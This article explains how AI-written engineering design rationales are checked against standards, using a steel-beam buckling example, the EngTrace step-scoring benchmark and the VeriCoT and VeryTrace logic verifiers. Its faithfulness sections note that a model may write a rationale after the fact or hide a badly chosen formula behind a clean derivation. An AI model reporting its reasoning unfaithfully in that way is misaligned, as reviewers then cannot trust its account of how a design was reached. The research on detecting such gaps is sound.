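# Checking AI-generated design rationales against engineering standards

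## Design rationales, engineering standards and what it means to check one against the other

A design rationale records why something was engineered the way it was, such as why a beam has a certain depth, why a valve sits upstream of a pump, or why the designer rejected a cheaper alloy. Engineers write rationales for colleagues, clients, regulators and whoever has to alter the design years later. AI systems can now write them too. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, can propose a beam and give a page of reasons for it in the same output. Engineered things also have to meet standards, which are published documents that set out what counts as strong enough or safe enough. Anyone who receives an AI-generated design therefore needs a way to check the reasons that come with it against the standards that apply.

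### What a rationale contains

Engineering researchers often start from Jintae Lee's definition of design rationale. In *Design rationale systems* (1997), Lee included the reasons behind a design decision, the justification for it, the alternatives, the trade-offs and the argument that led to the decision. *What is Design Rationale?*, a page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, sums this up as "the whole story behind the design".

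A calculation showing that a beam is strong enough gives only the justification. Lee's definition would also include the deeper, lighter beam that the designer rejected because it would have lowered the ceiling, and some account of how much extra steel the higher ceiling required.

Researchers have devised several ways to record design rationales. In the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, the designer records issues (design questions), positions (possible answers) and arguments for or against each position. For the beam, the issue might be which steel section carries the floor, the positions might be two sections from a manufacturer's catalogue, and the arguments might be their weight, depth and price. The record branches as it grows, and for a large design it becomes a sizeable network. Rolls-Royce has used a software version, the Design Rationale editor, to diagnose a problem. Questions,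 Options and Criteria, or QOC, has a similar structure, with explicit criteria for comparing the options. Designers produce a QOC record alongside the design, but it does not describe how the work unfolded.

In a plainer scheme, the writer states in ordinary prose the feature, the specification it has to meet, and the evidence that it does. The study behind it examined 28 final reports by student design teams at a university in California, then five published reports from government agencies and non-profit organisations. Twenty-two of the student reports contained at least one complete rationale, and 27 contained at least one with something missing. The professional reports were no better, with 86 passages marked as clear and 207 as missing information. Information was often missing where a writer used an industry standard or a test result. The writer would give the number without explaining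 how it bore on the decision, assuming that an expert reader would know.

Five reports are too few to represent a profession, but the habit matters because a checker needs the link between a feature and a standard to be stated. The scheme also covers less than Lee's definition, because it has no fixed place for alternatives and trade-offs.

Designers seldom keep up any of these records for long. Richer notations take more work to fill in, and the designer who does the work sees little immediate benefit. Some firms that tried to capture the reason for every decision eventually abandoned the software. Lee complained in 1997 that most rationale systems neglected practical matters such as cost and smooth integration. An engineer can now use a language model to produce a rationale in any of these formats within seconds, but checking it takes as long as it ever did, and possibly longer, because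 gaps are hard to notice in fluent text.

### Standards, clauses and conformity

Electropedia's *standard* (2013) defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Electropedia is the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a joint guide of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that ISO confirmed as current in August 2024. For a designer, building codes work the same way, whatever their legal status, and so do the rules of classification societies, which set requirements for ships and offshore structures and inspect against them.

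The unit of checking is the clause, a single numbered requirement. Its verb shows how binding it is. ISO/IEC's *Verbal forms for the expression of provisions* (2011) reserves "shall" for requirements that a user has to follow strictly to conform. It rules out "must" as a substitute so that readers don't confuse the document's requirements with legal ones. "Should" marks a recommendation. A checker that reads "should" as "shall" will reject sound designs, and the opposite mistake will make it accept unsound ones.

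Clauses also differ in how much judgment they require. In Eurocode 3, the European standard for steel structures, a clause on bending says that the moment the load produces, divided by the moment the section can resist, may not exceed 1. Two engineers with the same inputs will get the same answer, and so will a computer. A clause that requires "adequate" durability, or "reasonable" access for inspecting a weld, calls for judgment. An engineer has to decide what is adequate in a salty harbour, give reasons, and perhaps persuade a reviewer who would have decided otherwise. Many standards contain both sorts of clause, and a numerical clause may apply only under a condition that itself requires judgment.

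A design conforms when it meets every clause that applies to it. The official vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), does not define "conformity" itself, but it defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and the result can be negative. Its examples of objects include both a design and a claim. This is useful because a design and its rationale are separate objects, and a beam can be sound even if its rationale is bad, or fail despite a tidy one.

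The same vocabulary sorts assessments by who carries them out. Designers who check their own work are doing first-party assessment. Checks by a buyer, or by a regulator who enforces the law on users' behalf, are second-party. Only a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object counts as a third party. Under this scheme, a firm that has an AI system check its own output is still doing first-party assessment, even if it repeats the check many times.

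Conforming to a standard doesn't guarantee that a design is safe, because the standard itself can be inaccurate. For some steel members and loadings, certain Eurocode 3 formulas for combined forces give very inaccurate estimates of the load at which the member collapses, and some of these estimates are unsafely high.

### Verification, validation and audit

Engineers use several words for checking, each with a different meaning. Electropedia's *verification* (2024) defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that something fulfils its specified requirements. The evidence can come from an inspection, alternative calculations or a review of documents, so an engineer who reworks the numbers in a rationale is verifying. Electropedia's *validation* (2024) defines validation as confirmation that something fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use.

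The two come apart when the specification is wrong. Suppose that a client orders an office floor, the engineer designs the beams for office loads, and the tenant fills the room with paper archives. Verification against the specification succeeds and validation fails, with the same arithmetic in both. (The two definitions derive from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the basic vocabulary of quality management. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and modified some definitions.)

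An audit adds conditions on who does the checking and how. ERA's *Audit*, a page from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the ISO definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it against set criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. They usually arrive after the event, so they need an audit trail, a dated and tamper-evident record that lets an outsider reconstruct what people and programs did.

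In *StructureClaw* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out structural engineering work in stages, such a record shows whether an action occurred, whether the expected file was present, and whether the check at that stage accepted it. An engineer can use it to find a broken handoff, such as a run in which the system built a model of the structure but produced no analysis of it. The record is stronger evidence than the final text alone because it refers to what the software executed. But such records are "not by themselves proof of engineering correctness", and the paper does not claim exhaustive code compliance.

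### Free text and symbolic traces

A reasoning trace is the sequence of steps that an AI system writes on the way to an answer. In most systems it is free text, made up of ordinary sentences and some arithmetic. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026), a survey of reasoning models across 28 scientific disciplines, counts this as a major advantage because step-by-step working in natural language makes a model's decisions easier to audit. The survey also cites a medical diagnosis model that reached 95% accuracy while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect, a problem that checking only the answers would have missed.

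A symbolic trace is a reasoning trace in a notation with fixed rules, such as logic, code or typed steps, so that a program can check it. "The beam is comfortably strong enough" is free text. A symbolic version of the same thought might run:

M = w × L² / 8, with w = 20 kN/m and L = 6 m

R = W × f, with W = 400 cm³ and f = 275 N/mm²

Require: M / R ≤ 1

A program can recompute each line of a formalized rationale, catch a slip between centimetres and millimetres, and point to the line that fails. It can't do any of this with a word like "comfortably". Formalizing a rationale requires a person or program to translate its words into the notation, and no later check will catch a mistranslation.

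Lee (1993), in *The 1992 Workshop on Design Rationale Capture and Use*, described a range of records, from electronic notebooks in natural language, through templates with slots for requirements, alternatives and arguments, to completely formal ones, and tied the differences to each record's purpose. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a template of this kind for AI agents, a typed record of the claim, the reasoning it requires, the evidence, the tests, whatever failed or is missing, and the verdict. A program can confirm that every field has an entry, but it is harder to check whether the evidence supports the claim, and if the entry is prose, a reader has to decide. Assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable for a stated use, also fall between natural-language notes and completely formal records.

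The form of an argument also affects how people judge design proposals. In experiments, participants were more likely to reject a proposal when the argument for it was deductive, and more likely to accept it when the argument was abductive, meaning that it reasoned from the facts to a plausible explanation. If form can sway reviewers, it makes some sense to give part of the check to a program whose results don't depend on it.

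### A beam that passes and then fails

A steel beam spans 6 m between two supports and carries a factored load of 20 kN per metre. "Factored" means the engineer has already multiplied the expected load by safety factors. An AI system proposes a section for the beam and writes a rationale.

The rationale begins with the bending moment, the turning effect that the load produces inside the beam. The load comes to 120 kN in all, so each support pushes up with 60 kN. At midspan that push acts at a distance of 3 m and contributes 180 kNm. The 60 kN of load on the same half acts at an average distance of 1.5 m in the opposite direction and takes away 90 kNm. What remains is the textbook result:

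M = wL² / 8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm

Next comes the resistance. The section has a plastic modulus of 400 cm³, a measure of how well its shape resists bending once all the steel in it has reached yield, and the steel yields at 275 N/mm². In consistent units:

400,000 mm³ × 275 N/mm² = 110,000,000 Nmm = 110 kNm

The ratio is 90 / 110 = 0.82, and any ratio up to 1 passes. The rationale cites the bending clause and concludes that the beam conforms, with 18% of its resistance to spare.

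The trouble is along the top edge. When a beam sags, its top flange, the flat strip of steel that runs along the upper side, goes into compression. A long thin strip in compression tends to bow sideways, as a plastic ruler does when someone presses on its ends. A concrete slab that grips the flange will prevent this. With nothing to hold it, the flange can swing out and twist the whole beam before the steel reaches its yield strength. Engineers call this lateral-torsional buckling, and Eurocode 3 has a separate clause for it. The clause keeps the comparison of moment with resistance but multiplies the resistance by a reduction factor, χ:

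Buckling resistance = χ × W × f / γ

γ is a safety factor with a recommended value of 1.0. With an assumed χ of 0.6, the resistance drops to 66 kNm, the ratio becomes 90 / 66 = 1.36, and the beam fails the check. It would need a χ of at least 0.82 to pass.

The 0.6 is an assumption, though not a strange one. An engineer works out χ from the slenderness of the beam, λ, which is the square root of W × f divided by the critical moment (the moment at which an ideal, perfectly straight beam would buckle). For hot-rolled sections two more lines follow:

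Φ = 0.5 × [1 + α(λ − λ₀) + βλ²]

χ = 1 / [Φ + √(Φ² − βλ²)]

A worked example in *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a set of design guides, checks a member for buckling using α = 0.49, λ₀ = 0.4 and β = 0.75. The member's slenderness of 0.926 gives Φ = 0.950 and a reduction factor χ of 0.685. Its modulus of 2,194 cm³ and yield strength of 355 N/mm² give a resistance of 779 kNm without the reduction and 534 kNm with it. The applied moment is 616 kNm, so the ratio of moment to resistance is 0.79 in plain bending but 1.15 in the buckling check. A designer who checked only plain bending would have accepted a member that the guide marks "Fails". With the same α, λ₀ and β, the χ of 0.60 assumed for the 6 m beam corresponds to a slenderness of 1.065 and a critical moment of about 97 kNm. Another example in the guides, a simply supported beam with no sideways restraint, has a slenderness of 1.288, well above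 1.065.

Every step of the first rationale was correct. The formula suited the case, the units worked out, and the account of the bending clause was accurate. But the rationale left out the buckling clause, and nothing in the text showed the omission, because that clause applies due to a fact about the floor that the bending calculation never uses. An engineer may also have to judge whether that fact holds, for example by looking at how the builder will fix loose planks resting on a flange to decide whether they will keep it from moving sideways.

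### Five questions

Someone who reports having "checked the reasoning" behind this beam could mean an answer to any of these:

1. Is each step right?
2. Does each cited clause contain the requirement that the rationale takes from it?
3. Does the rationale cover every clause that applies?
4. Are the inputs true?
5. Does the rationale report how the designer, or the AI system, really reached the design?

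Checking the steps is the easiest part to automate, and the first rationale would pass. But the check requires mechanics as well as arithmetic, because the formula has to fit the beam. For a beam that rests freely on its supports under an even load, the largest moment is wL²/8. If the builder fixes both ends rigidly into walls, the largest moment is wL²/12, or 60 kNm, and it occurs at the walls.

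To check the citations, a reviewer needs the text of the standard in the right edition and for the right country. The values 0.4 and 0.75 in the buckling formula are recommendations, which a country may replace in its National Annex, and *Steel Buildings in Europe* advises designers to consult the annex of the country where the structure will be built. A rationale could cite the correct clause and contain no arithmetic errors, but still use the recommended values to reach a resistance that the local rules do not allow.

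The beam rationale failed on coverage, which is hard to check from the rationale alone because the mistake is an omission. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), a large set of engineering tasks for testing AI models, bases its criteria on how engineers review work in practice, where an evaluator has to reconstruct the complete reasoning path and "detect silent violations of constraints". For the beam, the checker would start from the standard, go through the clauses on steel beams, decide whether each one's conditions hold, and only then look at which of the applicable clauses the rationale deals with. This would turn up buckling, shear at the supports and the sag of the beam in use, all of which the rationale left out. For a whole building, the list of applicable clauses is very long, and somebody has to justify that it is the right list.

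Logic alone cannot establish the inputs. Someone has to measure the span, read the steel's certificate, and find out what the room is for. A different input can change the result. At a load of 25 kN/m instead of 20, the moment is 112.5 kNm and the beam fails even the plain bending check, at 1.02. The paper archive in the office was a failure of this kind, and a checker with only the rationale and the standard would have passed the design.

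The last question concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reports what actually produced the answer. An AI system might choose a section because similar beams in its training data had one like it, and write the calculation afterwards. That would not make the calculation less valid, and human engineers also tend to compile their rationales after the design is complete. If the other four questions have satisfactory answers, faithfulness hardly matters to whether this one beam conforms to the standard. It begins to matter when a reviewer relies on the rationale for more than the check covered, for instance by trusting that the system did weigh the alternatives it lists, or that it will treat the next beam in the same way. Logs only partly solve this problem. The trace in *StructureClaw*, for example, does not show reasoning that the system never recorded.

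## Checking an engineering calculation step by step (EngTrace)

To check the steps of a calculation, a program needs something to compare them with. *EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses templates that generate engineering problems together with worked solutions. The first version had 90 templates and compared each step of a model's solution with the reference solution, looking for similar wording and matching numbers. The best models got about 63% of the final answers right, but none scored above 20% on the steps. The step scores were probably too low, because a second model reviewed 4,118 unmatched steps from one of the models and classed 74% of them as valid work that took a different path. The current version, EngTrace, has 150 templates and mainly checks for the intermediate values that a solution should reach.

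### Problems that come with their working

A template is a short Python program. One of the civil engineering templates asks for the peak flow of rainwater off a piece of land:

Q = C × i × A / 360

C is a coefficient for how much of the rain runs off, i is the rainfall intensity in millimetres per hour, and A is the area in hectares. The program draws plausible values, calculates Q, and prints a question and a solution with every step filled in. Sometimes it draws a site with two land uses, and the solution then needs an extra step to average the two coefficients. In 92 of the 150 templates, the reasoning varies like this between problems, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by putting new numbers into a memorized solution.

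The templates draw on standard textbooks, with 30 each for chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. Gull and colleagues generated 15 problems from each template, or 2,250 in all. The program calculates every quantity on the way to the answer, so they could also keep the intermediate values. They call these values milestones and use only those that the worked solution prints and the question does not already give.

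A mistake in a template would spoil the marks on all 15 of its problems, so the team certified the templates in three stages. First, they ran each template 500 times and recomputed the printed calculations. Three language models then reviewed the templates, and the team revised the ones the models flagged. Finally, fifteen experts, three for each branch of engineering, reviewed every template in their branch. For each template, the expert had to solve a problem by hand before seeing the official solution.

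The team also mixed four deliberately incorrect templates into each branch's set. One calculated the effective stress in a soil by adding the water pressure to the total stress instead of subtracting it. Another used an exponent of 3/4 instead of 2/3 in Manning's equation for open-channel flow. The experts knew there were planted errors but not where, and every expert rejected all four templates, for 60 rejections out of 60. A majority of the experts also rejected 15 of the 147 unaltered templates that the language models had passed, and it took six rounds of revision and review before all three experts had approved every template.

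All 20 planted errors introduced a wrong number into the written solution, and in 15 of them the error carried through to the final answer, where solving the problem by hand would reveal it. The 60 out of 60 result therefore doesn't measure how often an expert would notice a rule misstated in words when the number was right.

### Scoring one wrong answer

One problem in the set asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K and supplies the formula:

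μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(M × T) / (σ² × Ω)

The molar mass M is 146.06 g/mol, the molecular diameter σ is 5.128 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the collision integral Ω, a correction for how the molecules attract and repel each other, is 1.1895. M × T is 62,805.8, the numerator is 6.690 × 10⁻⁴, and the denominator is 31.28. The viscosity is therefore 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ pascal-seconds. Qwen3-235B-2507, a model from Alibaba, answered 6.762 × 10⁻⁵.

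The final-answer test compares a model's answer ŷ with the reference y. It accepts the answer if, for some conversion factor c,

|c × ŷ − y| ≤ the largest of ε|y|, u(y) and c × u(ŷ)

ε is a tolerance of about 0.2%, and u is one unit in the last digit shown, so an answer can still pass if the model rounded a little early. The last term is capped at 1% of y. The factor c can be 1 or a unit conversion such as 60 or 1,000, so an answer in kilonewtons can match a reference in newtons. The test ignores signs because conventions about direction differ. Qwen's answer is 216% too high and no conversion factor brings it within tolerance, so it scores 0.

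Milestone coverage measures how much of the reference working appears in the response:

m(r) = |R(r)| / |M|

M is now the set of milestones for the problem, and R(r) is the set that response r reaches. A program searches the whole response for each milestone's value, with a tolerance of 0.5% and the same sort of conversion factors. Any milestone it can't find goes to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade, which for EngTrace is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The judge decides whether the response reached the value in another form, took a valid route that didn't need it, or missed it. Only values the response reached count towards the score.

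The viscosity problem has seven milestones. The program found one, M × T, which Qwen had written as 62.8058. The judge accepted two more, σ² and the denominator, and ruled that the numerator and the viscosity were missing. It called the other two unnecessary because an engineer would use them to look up Ω, which the question already gives. The score is 3/7, or 0.43. A perfect solution that skipped the two unnecessary values would score only 5/7.

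Gull and colleagues penalize a solution for leaving out a milestone even when the judge considers it unnecessary, because the judge can wrongly excuse milestones. They gave it 88 false ones, made by multiplying true values by 1.37. The judge never marked a false value as reached, but it excused 22 of them as unnecessary. If excused milestones had counted toward the score, models would have received credit for values that had nothing to do with the problem.

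The arithmetic check needs no reference solution. It recomputes each displayed calculation from the numbers in it and flags the result unless it is a correct rounding. For instance, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, because the true value is 0.95263, but it passes 0.9526. In Qwen's response it flagged this line:

(2.1155 × 10⁻⁵) / (3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 6.762 × 10⁻⁵

The division actually gives 6.763 × 10¹³. Qwen had converted the molar mass to kilograms and the diameter to metres, but the formula's constant is meant for grams and ångströms. This made the viscosity absurd, and the response gave almost the right digits but with an exponent believable for a gas. The check flagged the line where the exponent changed, but the conversions that caused the error were arithmetically correct.

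To look for such mistakes, the team also sends the judge the problem, the reference solution and every step the arithmetic check did not flag. The judge labels each step as a conceptual error, a calculation error, a correct alternative, or something else, such as nonsense.

### How well the checks agree with experts

To test the scoring, Gull and colleagues had five language models answer 60 problems each. Fifteen experts then labelled every step, milestone and final answer in the 300 responses. The final-answer test gave the same verdict as the experts (correct, partly correct or incorrect) on 93% of the responses. Milestone matching with the judge's help found 99% of the milestones that the experts had marked as reached, and 93% of the milestones it credited were also credited by the experts.

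The checks were much worse at finding flawed steps inside responses with a correct final answer. The arithmetic check and the judge together found 36% of those steps, and about 70% of their flags were right. The 36% figure uses arithmetic flags from the team's original scoring. The current arithmetic check finds 43% by itself. Of the judge's 15 flags in these responses, 7 were right.

These figures may also slightly overstate performance, because the team used the same 300 responses to choose most of the settings. Experts later read samples from the models that EngTrace ranks and confirmed that 171 of the 189 arithmetic flags were real errors.

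Of the 178 flawed steps that the experts found behind correct answers, 175 were calculation slips. Whether the answer was correct also predicted very well whether the experts judged the reasoning sound, so a reviewer who checked only the answers in this material would seldom have been badly wrong. That makes it hard to tell a good checker of reasoning from a bad one. *PRIME* (2026), a set of test problems for automatic verifiers in mathematics and engineering, addresses this by having experts label the answer and the whole derivation separately. It then scores verifiers on whether they recognize responses in which both are valid.

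### Results for eleven models

The table gives each model's final-answer accuracy, counting a partly correct answer as half, and its average milestone coverage. In the last column, milestones that the judge called unnecessary no longer count against the model.

| Model | Final answers | Milestone coverage | Coverage without unnecessary milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.899 | 0.982 |
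| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 0.922 | 0.984 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 0.912 | 0.966 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 0.897 | 0.962 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 0.884 | 0.959 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 0.812 | 0.872 |

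Final-answer accuracy barely separates the strongest models, with only three of the ten pairs among the top five showing a statistically reliable difference. A larger model, GPT-5.4, got 99.7% on a subset of 450 problems when allowed to reason before answering, so scores have little room left to improve. Milestone coverage separates even fewer pairs, and most of the coverage the better models lose is on milestones their solutions may not have needed.

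The working contains more mistakes than the answers suggest. The arithmetic check flagged at least one calculation in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers. Only 12 of the 3,077 flags arose because a model carried unrounded values from line to line while printing rounded ones. The mistakes are mostly harmless to the answers, which counted as correct because they were within tolerance, but they matter more to a reviewer, who can't reproduce the answer from the written working.

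Offering the models a calculator did not fix this. On the 450-problem subset, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to run Python code on 66% of the problems, yet the share of its correct answers with a flagged calculation fell only from 13.6% to 12.8%. Reasoning before answering had a larger effect on GPT-5.4, whose share fell from 11.7% to 2.7%. A program can recompute these lines very easily, so a firm that receives such working has little excuse for leaving the slips in.

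### The wrong rule with the right arithmetic

A program can find an arithmetic error from the line that contains it, because the error makes that line inconsistent. A line that misapplies a rule can still be consistent, so the checker also needs information from outside the line, such as the correct formula or when it applies.

The expert study contained almost no correct answers with conceptual errors in their reasoning, so Gull and colleagues created some by misstating a rule, formula or criterion in each of 60 clean responses without changing any digits. One response calculated the flow in a rectangular channel, which requires the hydraulic radius R. This is the cross-sectional area of the water, A, divided by the length of channel wall and bed that the water touches, P. They changed the step from R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m to R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m.

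The division is right, and both the value and the final answer match the milestone. The arithmetic check and both number-matching tests missed all 60 altered steps. The team then showed the steps to four LLM judges one at a time. Grok 4.6 labelled 22 of the 60 as errors, GPT-5 labelled 20 and Claude Opus 4.5 labelled 8, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro caught 16 of the 51 for which it returned a reply. The same judges caught between 43 and 52 of 60 altered digits. None of them flagged the unaltered versions of the steps. A reviewer should probably check a formula if a judge objects to it, but the lack of an objection is little evidence that the formula is right.

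A check of units would have caught the error in the channel example, because P / A has units of one over metres. EngTrace's matching compares only values. But many wrong rules have the right units, such as a beam formula for the wrong end condition or a strength formula that ignores buckling.

The planted step stated the wrong rule, but the calculation used the right one. If a designer had actually used P / A, the hydraulic radius would be 7.5 / 6.48 = 1.157. Flow in Manning's equation grows with R to the power 2/3, so the calculated flow would be about 22% too high. EngTrace would mark the answer wrong because it has the correct flow to compare it with, but a reviewer of a real drainage design doesn't. If the standard requires the channel to carry a certain flow, a channel with too little capacity could pass with every line of arithmetic correct. The 6 m beam that passed in plain bending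 and failed in buckling was a similar case.

A clause requires a particular comparison under particular conditions, so a calculation that misapplies the rule by making a different comparison doesn't show whether the design conforms, however accurate it is. In *TPS-CalcBench*, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) make a related point about heat shields for hypersonic vehicles. They consider a model that gives a plausible but physically unjustified number more dangerous than one that refuses to answer, because nothing prompts the engineer to check it.

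How often models choose the wrong rule depends on the problems. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four of the models on EngTrace and attributed 87 mainly to calculation errors, 23 to a wrong formula or principle, and 13 to a wrong setup or assumption. Wrong formulas accounted for 3% of the experts' judgments on easy problems and 28% on advanced ones. In *TPS-CalcBench*, which has graduate-level problems, errors in choosing the formula made up the largest share of reasoning failures. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a study of models that work from images as well as text, also found that wrong formulas often caused failures in fluid mechanics, and it lists using a formula outside its range of validity as an error type. EngTrace often prints the formula in the question, as in the viscosity and rainwater problems, which probably keeps its count of wrong formulas low.

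A model may detect that a solution contains a mistake but fail to locate it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on worked solutions for trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. Each solution had one planted error, and the models had to judge whether the work was correct. For one kind of error, 55 responses failed the test. In 27 of these, the model marked the work as correct, and in 24 it objected but identified the wrong step. Real student work is messier than these solutions, so the paper treats its scores as an upper limit.

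### From examination problems to designs

The problems in EngTrace resemble examination questions in that they give the inputs and most have one right answer. In the rainwater problem, the solver receives the formula, the coefficient, the rainfall and the area. In practice, a drainage engineer would have to choose the method, decide which storm to design for, and find out what the neighbouring land will look like in twenty years. Engineers make most of the decisions that a design rationale is supposed to explain before a real problem is as fully specified as the one in the template.

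A new design doesn't come with a reference derivation either, but engineers can sometimes get an independent result to check against. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, describe a structural design system that uses textbook solutions for simple beams and requires the computer analysis to agree with them to within 1%. For continuous beams and frames, it uses a second model in separate software and allows a difference of 2–3%. The system then compares the results with fixed limits, such as a maximum sag of 1/250 of the span for a simply supported beam. This is a sensible way to catch a bad analysis, but it doesn't test the reasons behind the results. If both models treat the beam's top flange as held in place by a slab, they will agree even if there is no slab. Other methods try to check the reasoning without a reference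 derivation by translating the written steps into logic.

Even a good reference solution covers only one way of reaching the answer. One EngTrace problem gives the velocity of a fluid as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at x = 1.3 and y = 1.1. The reference calculates two slopes at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. A model simplified the expression to 3x first and got 3.9 in one line. Its method was arguably neater, but it passed only one of the three milestones, so it scored 1/3 for coverage. A design problem has many more acceptable routes, and they can lead to different results. *StructureClaw* has the same difficulty, because its reference models may not cover every solution that an engineer would accept as equivalent.

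*Toward Engineering AGI* avoids the problem by setting open design tasks in nine fields of engineering and simulating each design the model proposes. Any design that meets the requirements can pass. But the simulation doesn't check the model's reasons for choosing a design, so a model could pass with a poor rationale.

EngTrace also checks only the solution that a model presents, not the long passage of reasoning that many models now write first and some services return separately. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the median response used 3,060 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the median for the separate reasoning was 2,380. The model could try several formulas in its reasoning, choose one for a bad reason, and then write out a clean derivation, and EngTrace would score only the derivation.

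## Translating written reasoning into logic (VeriCoT and VeryTrace)

An engineer reviewing a new design usually has no reference solution, but can still check whether each step of the rationale follows from the facts and the earlier steps. A program can do the same once the written reasoning is translated into a notation with fixed rules. VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic. VeryTrace (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the reasoning into something closer to a computer program and runs as much of it as possible. Between them, the two teams tested their methods on logic exercises, tax law, biomedical questions, competition mathematics, robot planning and family relationships, but not on engineering standards.

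### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT writes each step as a formula in first-order logic, a notation for stating properties and relations of objects, with symbols for "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). It passes the formulas to Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together). Z3 can also test whether premises entail a conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and checks whether they can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows from the premises.

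Each step goes through the same sequence:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using names that earlier formulas introduced. If those are not enough, it declares new names and tries again, up to three times. VeriCoT marks a step that still has no translation as untranslatable.
2. Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts the statements accepted so far. If it does, VeriCoT marks the step as a contradiction.
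3. Z3 checks whether the formula follows from those statements. If it does, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts anything, the language model proposes premises to support it and attributes each one to the source text or to common sense. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the accepted statements. If the step follows with the help of the rest, VeriCoT accepts it. Otherwise it marks the step as ungrounded.

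An LLM judge can then check whether the source text supports the premises drawn from it, and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable in context.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a trace about whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, because Z3 has no rule that connects birth years with ages. The language model supplies one as common sense:

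∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

The step now follows. The next step in the trace is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The source document's wider rule, for children under 21, implies this one. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premise.

The age rule says only that Charlie is no older than 18, so he could be 15. Z3 would therefore find no contradiction between the rule and the step "Charlie is at most 15". By VeriCoT's own definitions, the step would be ungrounded unless the language model found a premise to support it. The paper instead says VeriCoT would report the step as inconsistent with the rule, which confuses a lack of support with a contradiction.

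### How VeryTrace checks a trace

VeryTrace translates in two stages. In the first, a language model reads only the problem and extracts its context, which consists of the starting facts, the assumptions that hold throughout, and the constraints. Some constraints apply at every point, such as a rule that a robot may never enter a certain square, and others only at the end, such as reaching the target. In the second stage, a language model receives the problem, the context and the written reasoning, and translates the reasoning into four types of step:

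- COMPUTE gives a variable a value by means of an expression that a program can run.
- ASSUME takes a premise from the context.
- DEDUCE draws an inference in one of a few set forms, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". There is also a looser form for inferences that fit none of the others.
- CONCLUDE gives the final answer.

A program confirms that each step has the required fields and relies only on facts and earlier steps. It also recomputes the COMPUTE steps and tests every constraint it can run. An LLM judge checks the ASSUME and DEDUCE steps, the constraints written in ordinary language, and whether the conclusion follows. If anything fails, the model that wrote the reasoning receives the location of the failure and an explanation, then tries again, for up to five rounds.

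Zhong and colleagues keep the two stages separate because a translator that has read the reasoning may change the problem to fit it. If a robot's route crosses a forbidden square, the translator might leave out the rule about that square, and the route would pass. A model that extracts the rules before receiving the route can't adjust them to fit.

The separation makes the reasoning unlikely to remove a rule, but the reasoning can still introduce a convenient assumption. The second-stage instructions require the translator to add to the context any assumption or constraint that appears only in the reasoning.

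### The beam in both notations

Consider the 6 m beam that passed in plain bending and failed in buckling. In VeriCoT's notation, the main steps of its rationale might be:

moment(beam) = 90

resistance(beam) = 110

PassesBending(beam)

Conforms(beam)

The first two steps need the load, the span, the section's properties and two textbook formulas as premises. The third follows from the bending clause:

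∀x: moment(x) ≤ resistance(x) → PassesBending(x)

Nothing so far supports the last step, so the language model has to propose a premise. The simplest one that works is false:

∀x: PassesBending(x) → Conforms(x)

This premise contradicts nothing, and Z3 would accept the conclusion if the premise were included. Only the judge could reject the premise, and the LLM judges in the EngTrace study missed most of the misstated rules.

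Now suppose that the premises include the buckling clause. If those two clauses were the whole standard, the rule would be:

∀x: Conforms(x) ↔ PassesBending(x) ∧ (Restrained(x) ∨ moment(x) ≤ χ(x) × resistance(x))

Here χ is the buckling reduction factor, and "Restrained" means the top flange can't move sideways. With the χ of 0.6 assumed earlier, the beam fails the comparison of moments, so whether it conforms depends on whether it is restrained, which the rationale never mentions. Z3 can make all the premises true with the beam either restrained or unrestrained, so the conclusion neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them. VeriCoT therefore has to look for a premise about restraint.

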